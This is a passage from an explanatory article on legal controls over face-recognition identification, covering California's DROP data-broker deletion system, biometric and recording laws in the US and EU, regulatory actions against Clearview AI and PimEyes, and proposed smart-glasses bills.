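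DROP converts each detail, such as an email address, into a scrambled code called a hash, so brokers don't receive a readable list of names. The same detail always gives the same hash, so a broker can hash its own records and look for matches. Since August, brokers have had to collect the requests and delete matching records within 45 days, according to *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) by CalPrivacy, the state agency that runs the system.

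More than 300,000 residents had joined by the start of June, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). By the start of October the total was over 550,000, still only about 1.4% of the state's 39 million people.

CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), published on 6 October, reports that 99% of the consumers had had their information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. The second figure is impressive for a system that had been processing requests for about two months. But the requests go to more than 650 brokers, so someone may still appear on the people-search site that a stranger uses, even after 100 brokers have deleted their data.

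Public records are a bigger gap, because brokers don't have to delete publicly available information and many addresses on people-search sites come from such records. DROP could therefore remove a phone number that a site bought from another broker but leave the home address.

Matching can fail too. Suppose a site still lists Ines Halloway, the woman in the invented bus stop example, as Ines Corley, with an old phone number and email address. A request with her current details may not match that record, which is why CalPrivacy recommends adding more identifiers. DROP doesn't ask for a photograph, so even a face search engine that registered as a broker would have no photo to compare with its records.

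The agency reported at its August board meeting that only about 30% of brokers had begun processing requests, according to Adam Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?*, a compliance vendor's article. The duty had begun only days earlier, and brokers had until 29 October to complete their first cycle, according to National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY REMINDER*.

California has also fined data brokers. LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, required people to give the last four digits of their Social Security number before they could opt out, according to the California Governor's Office's *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026). It also failed to register on time. It was fined $116,490, while Cybba and SalesIntel Research were fined $52,400 and $36,400 over registration failures, according to Mondaq's *California Data Broker Developments*. These cases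 show that California can fine companies in other states, at least for breaches as easy to detect as a missing registration.

Checking whether a broker has deleted a record is harder, because brokers report the results in DROP themselves. According to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates*, rules that CalPrivacy proposed on 13 November would require independent auditors to test the deletion systems instead of relying on managers' assurances, and the first reports would be due in November 2028.

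From January 2027, brokers will have 30 days instead of 45 to process requests. Another new law will let Californians ask ordinary businesses to delete personal information obtained from other sources, not just information collected directly from them, according to Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026). A business may keep a minimal record of the request so that it doesn't add the same information again when it next buys data. People who opted out of PimEyes faced this problem of removed information returning.

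### The law for the wearer

The Star reports that when a Harvard student asked whether I-XRAY was legal, Nguyen said he and Ardayfio had violated some companies' terms of service but not the law. He was probably right about the identification itself. Hartzog said Massachusetts doesn't prohibit identifying people with face recognition, but does forbid recording conversations without consent, even in public.

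In *Commonwealth v. Hyde* (2001), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the conviction of a driver who had secretly taped police officers during a traffic stop. If Nguyen's glasses recorded the conversation with Hoda, it is less certain whether that was legal, because Hoda didn't notice the light on the glasses. A court would have to decide whether recording with a small visible light counts as secret. Either way, Massachusetts law was stricter about recording a stranger's voice than about finding the stranger's home address.

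Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), enacted in 2008, requires a private entity to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. The act defines private entities to include individuals, so it could apply to someone wearing smart glasses whose own software scans passers-by. It is less clear whether the act covers a wearer who only uploads a photograph to a face search engine, because the search engine then does the scanning.

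The Texas law on biometric identifiers also requires consent, but only when someone captures a face scan for a commercial purpose, so it does not cover a wearer who scans a face merely out of curiosity.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of information about identifiable people. A photograph becomes biometric data when software extracts an embedding from it, as Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* explains. Article 9 then prohibits using the embedding to identify the person unless one of ten exceptions, such as explicit consent, applies.

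The GDPR exempts a "purely personal or household activity". In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover a camera that a man had put up after attacks on his house, because it also filmed the public footpath. Glasses that photograph everyone the wearer faces seem rather similar to that camera. An occasional holiday photo with strangers in the background is easier to defend as personal, but it would be much harder to defend if the wearer ran the strangers' faces through a search engine.

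### The law for glasses makers and AI providers

A company has more to lose than a wearer. Facebook paid $650 million to settle users' BIPA lawsuit over its photo tagging. Individuals can sue under that act for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas law, but the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same kind of tagging. These sums help explain why technology companies hesitated to release face recognition.

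Keeping the gallery on the wearer's phone might weaken such claims. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a BIPA case about Face ID because users controlled the data on their own devices, so Apple neither possessed nor collected it. Meta could make a similar argument for a feature like NameTag. But the case may not be much of a precedent, because Apple's users had chosen to scan their own faces, while a bystander hasn't agreed to a scan and can't control the data on the wearer's phone.

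A smart glasses maker selling in Europe can't rely on the wearer's household exemption, because the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for personal activities. But bystanders may struggle to use their rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a statement on smart glasses that people may not know a device has recorded them and have no relationship with its maker, according to Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026).

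The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, tried to stop Name Tag before Meta released anything. On 13 February 2026, the day The New York Times reported on the plan, EPIC (2026) sent letters urging the Federal Trade Commission and regulators in nine states to investigate and block it. EPIC warned that wearers could identify people at protests, clinics and places of worship. The nine states did not include Illinois or Texas, whose biometric laws would apply directly. Meta removed most of the software four months later, right after WIRED's report, so the press coverage probably influenced the decision more than the letters did.

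The Illinois and Texas laws cover face scans, so they don't apply to an AI provider whose model only reads names on web pages. The GDPR does apply, because names and addresses are personal data however they were obtained. In Europe, the operator of an identification chain would therefore need a legal basis for the reading and lookup steps as well as the face search.

The EU's AI Act adds less protection than its reputation suggests, because its ban on real-time face recognition in public spaces applies to law enforcement, not to a private person wearing smart glasses. Its most relevant provision here covers the databases of face images that search engines compare photos against.

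### Clearview AI and PimEyes in Europe

The AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance footage. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Regulators could already act against such databases under the GDPR, with mixed results.

Matthias Marx, a security researcher in Hamburg, discovered that Clearview AI had a profile of him and filed a complaint, supported by the Austrian privacy group noyb. In January 2021, the city's data protection authority provisionally found the profile illegal and told Clearview to delete it, but did not order the company to delete everybody else's, according to noyb's *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021).

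Austria's regulator also ordered Clearview AI to delete a single complainant's data, but did not impose a fine or a general ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. Decisions like these work much like an opt-out but take far longer.

France went further and fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022, then another €5.2 million in April 2023 for failing to comply. The regulator rejected Clearview's argument that the GDPR didn't apply to it because it had no premises or customers in France. Lupa.cz reports that Clearview still has not appointed the EU representative the GDPR requires. Clearview had more than 60 billion images by May 2025.

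An Illinois case changed Clearview's business more clearly. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the company under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses and individuals anywhere in the United States. Clearview was a US company that an Illinois court could reach, which probably mattered more than how strict the state's law was compared with Europe's.

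The law has been harder to enforce against PimEyes. Marx complained to the Hamburg authority about the company in July 2020. By August 2022, the authority was arguing that it couldn't enforce a decision, according to noyb's case log. More than five years after the complaint, it concluded that PimEyes was acting unlawfully but sent only an "information letter", because the company seemed to be in Dubai and didn't answer enquiries. PimEyes had previously given addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*. The company still describes its service as "GDPR Compliant" on its home page.

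Marx sued the authority on 30 April 2026, according to MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026). If he wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint. noyb argues that the authority could freeze the company's funds in Europe, make its service providers delete data, or act against its Georgian director personally. The authority may be right that some of these measures would fail, but it can hardly know without trying them.

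The AI Act gives Germany another chance to act against PimEyes. In summer 2026, the government put the Bundesnetzagentur, its federal network regulator, in charge of enforcing the act. The agency can demand documents from PimEyes, order it to stop scraping and eventually require it to leave the EU market. By October, the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not comment on current or planned cases, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*.

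The government has proposed letting federal police search the web by face, including through outside services. To reconcile this with the AI Act, the justice ministry argues that the act's ban on scraping applies only if an AI system does the scraping. Parliament's research service reads the act similarly.

This reading could undermine the ban, since a crawler can download pictures without AI and a neural network can compute the embeddings afterwards. If separating these steps exempted a police supplier from the ban, PimEyes could claim the same exemption.

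No court has ruled on these points, so this table is an approximate summary of the law. The last column describes Massachusetts at the time of the Harvard demonstration.

| | European Union | Illinois | Texas | Massachusetts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer | GDPR, unless the use is purely personal | BIPA, if the wearer's own software scans faces | Biometric law only for commercial purposes | Ban on secret sound recording, but not on naming people |
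| Glasses maker | GDPR | BIPA, if it collects face scans | Consent for commercial face scans | No biometric law |
| Face search engine | GDPR and the AI Act's scraping ban | BIPA | Consent for commercial face scans | No biometric law |
| AI provider | GDPR, even for text alone | BIPA only for face scans | Biometric law only for face scans | No biometric law |
| Data broker | GDPR, with a right to request deletion | BIPA doesn't cover addresses | Biometric law doesn't cover addresses | No biometric law |

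### Bills on smart glasses

US lawmakers have mostly tried to regulate recording rather than identification. California's legislature passed SB 1130, which would have required wearable recording devices to have a light or other signal from 2028. It would also have banned selling technology to hide the signal and punished people who secretly recorded others in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*.

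*Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Newsom acknowledged the privacy risk but considered the bill too broad. He had a point about its definition, which covered any device worn on the body that could record sound or video or transmit either to another device, according to National Law Review's *California Bill to Address Wearable Recording Devices, including Glasses*. Wireless earphones with a microphone would seem to qualify.

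Newsom's other objection was that California already bans recording people without consent in private spaces. This is less convincing, because that ban doesn't require a light to help people notice the recording. Even if signed, though, the bill would not have stopped a wearer from photographing a stranger on the street with the light on and running a face search on the photo.

A Pennsylvania bill, HB 2603, would also require a recording light and could lead to fines for retailers, according to *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (Littlechild, 2026). It was still waiting for the state Senate in late November, according to WPXI's *Thinking of buying smart glasses for the holidays?*. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the legislature's two-year session ends on 30 November.

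Bans in particular buildings have come faster. New York prohibited AI-enabled smart glasses in all state courthouses in July 2026, and the courts service in England and Wales announced in August that it would confiscate them at the door. Guards can enforce these bans because everybody passes through an entrance, which isn't true of a train station.

*How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Alex Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, opposes rules aimed at one technology. It recommends using existing laws against misuse and passing a comprehensive federal privacy law. Existing laws can work well when someone commits a recognised offence. In the UK's first criminal case involving smart glasses, a man pleaded guilty to voyeurism for recording sex with a woman without her consent.

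Ambrose's argument works less well for identification, because in a state like Massachusetts, identifying a stranger may not be an offence until the user stalks or harasses them. A federal law could fill that gap, and if it didn't mention glasses, it would also cover phones. Until Congress passes one, Ambrose's approach leaves the gap open.

### When one operator complies and another doesn't

These controls apply to different people and companies. A law requiring recording lights applies to companies that sell smart glasses, but not to people who use other cameras. DROP applies to registered data brokers, but covers only Californians who sign up. PimEyes can enforce its terms only against users it catches breaking them. BIPA works best against companies with money or staff in the United States.

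If one operator complies, the benefit depends on how many of the same people its competitors can find. Suppose, using invented figures, that PimEyes could find 60 out of 100 strangers and a rival abroad could find 40, including 30 whom PimEyes could also find. Together they would find 70. If PimEyes shut down, the rival would still find its 40, so the closure would protect 30 people. Closing the largest engine would therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't end face search. But an individual who opts out of PimEyes alone may gain nothing, because a rival may still find them.

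Many people-search sites buy or copy the same records, so deleting an address from one doesn't help much if another still has it. A single request that reaches 650 brokers is therefore far more useful than 650 separate forms. But California law can't keep a county's property records secret from a site that never registers as a data broker.

An operator abroad still depends on companies that regulators can reach. PimEyes sells subscriptions, and Marx says that its payment provider has a branch in the Netherlands. A regulator could order that provider to freeze the money, even if the operator in Dubai never responds. This would make it harder for PimEyes to earn money from Germans while ignoring German regulators, but it would not delete the gallery or work against an engine with no European customers.
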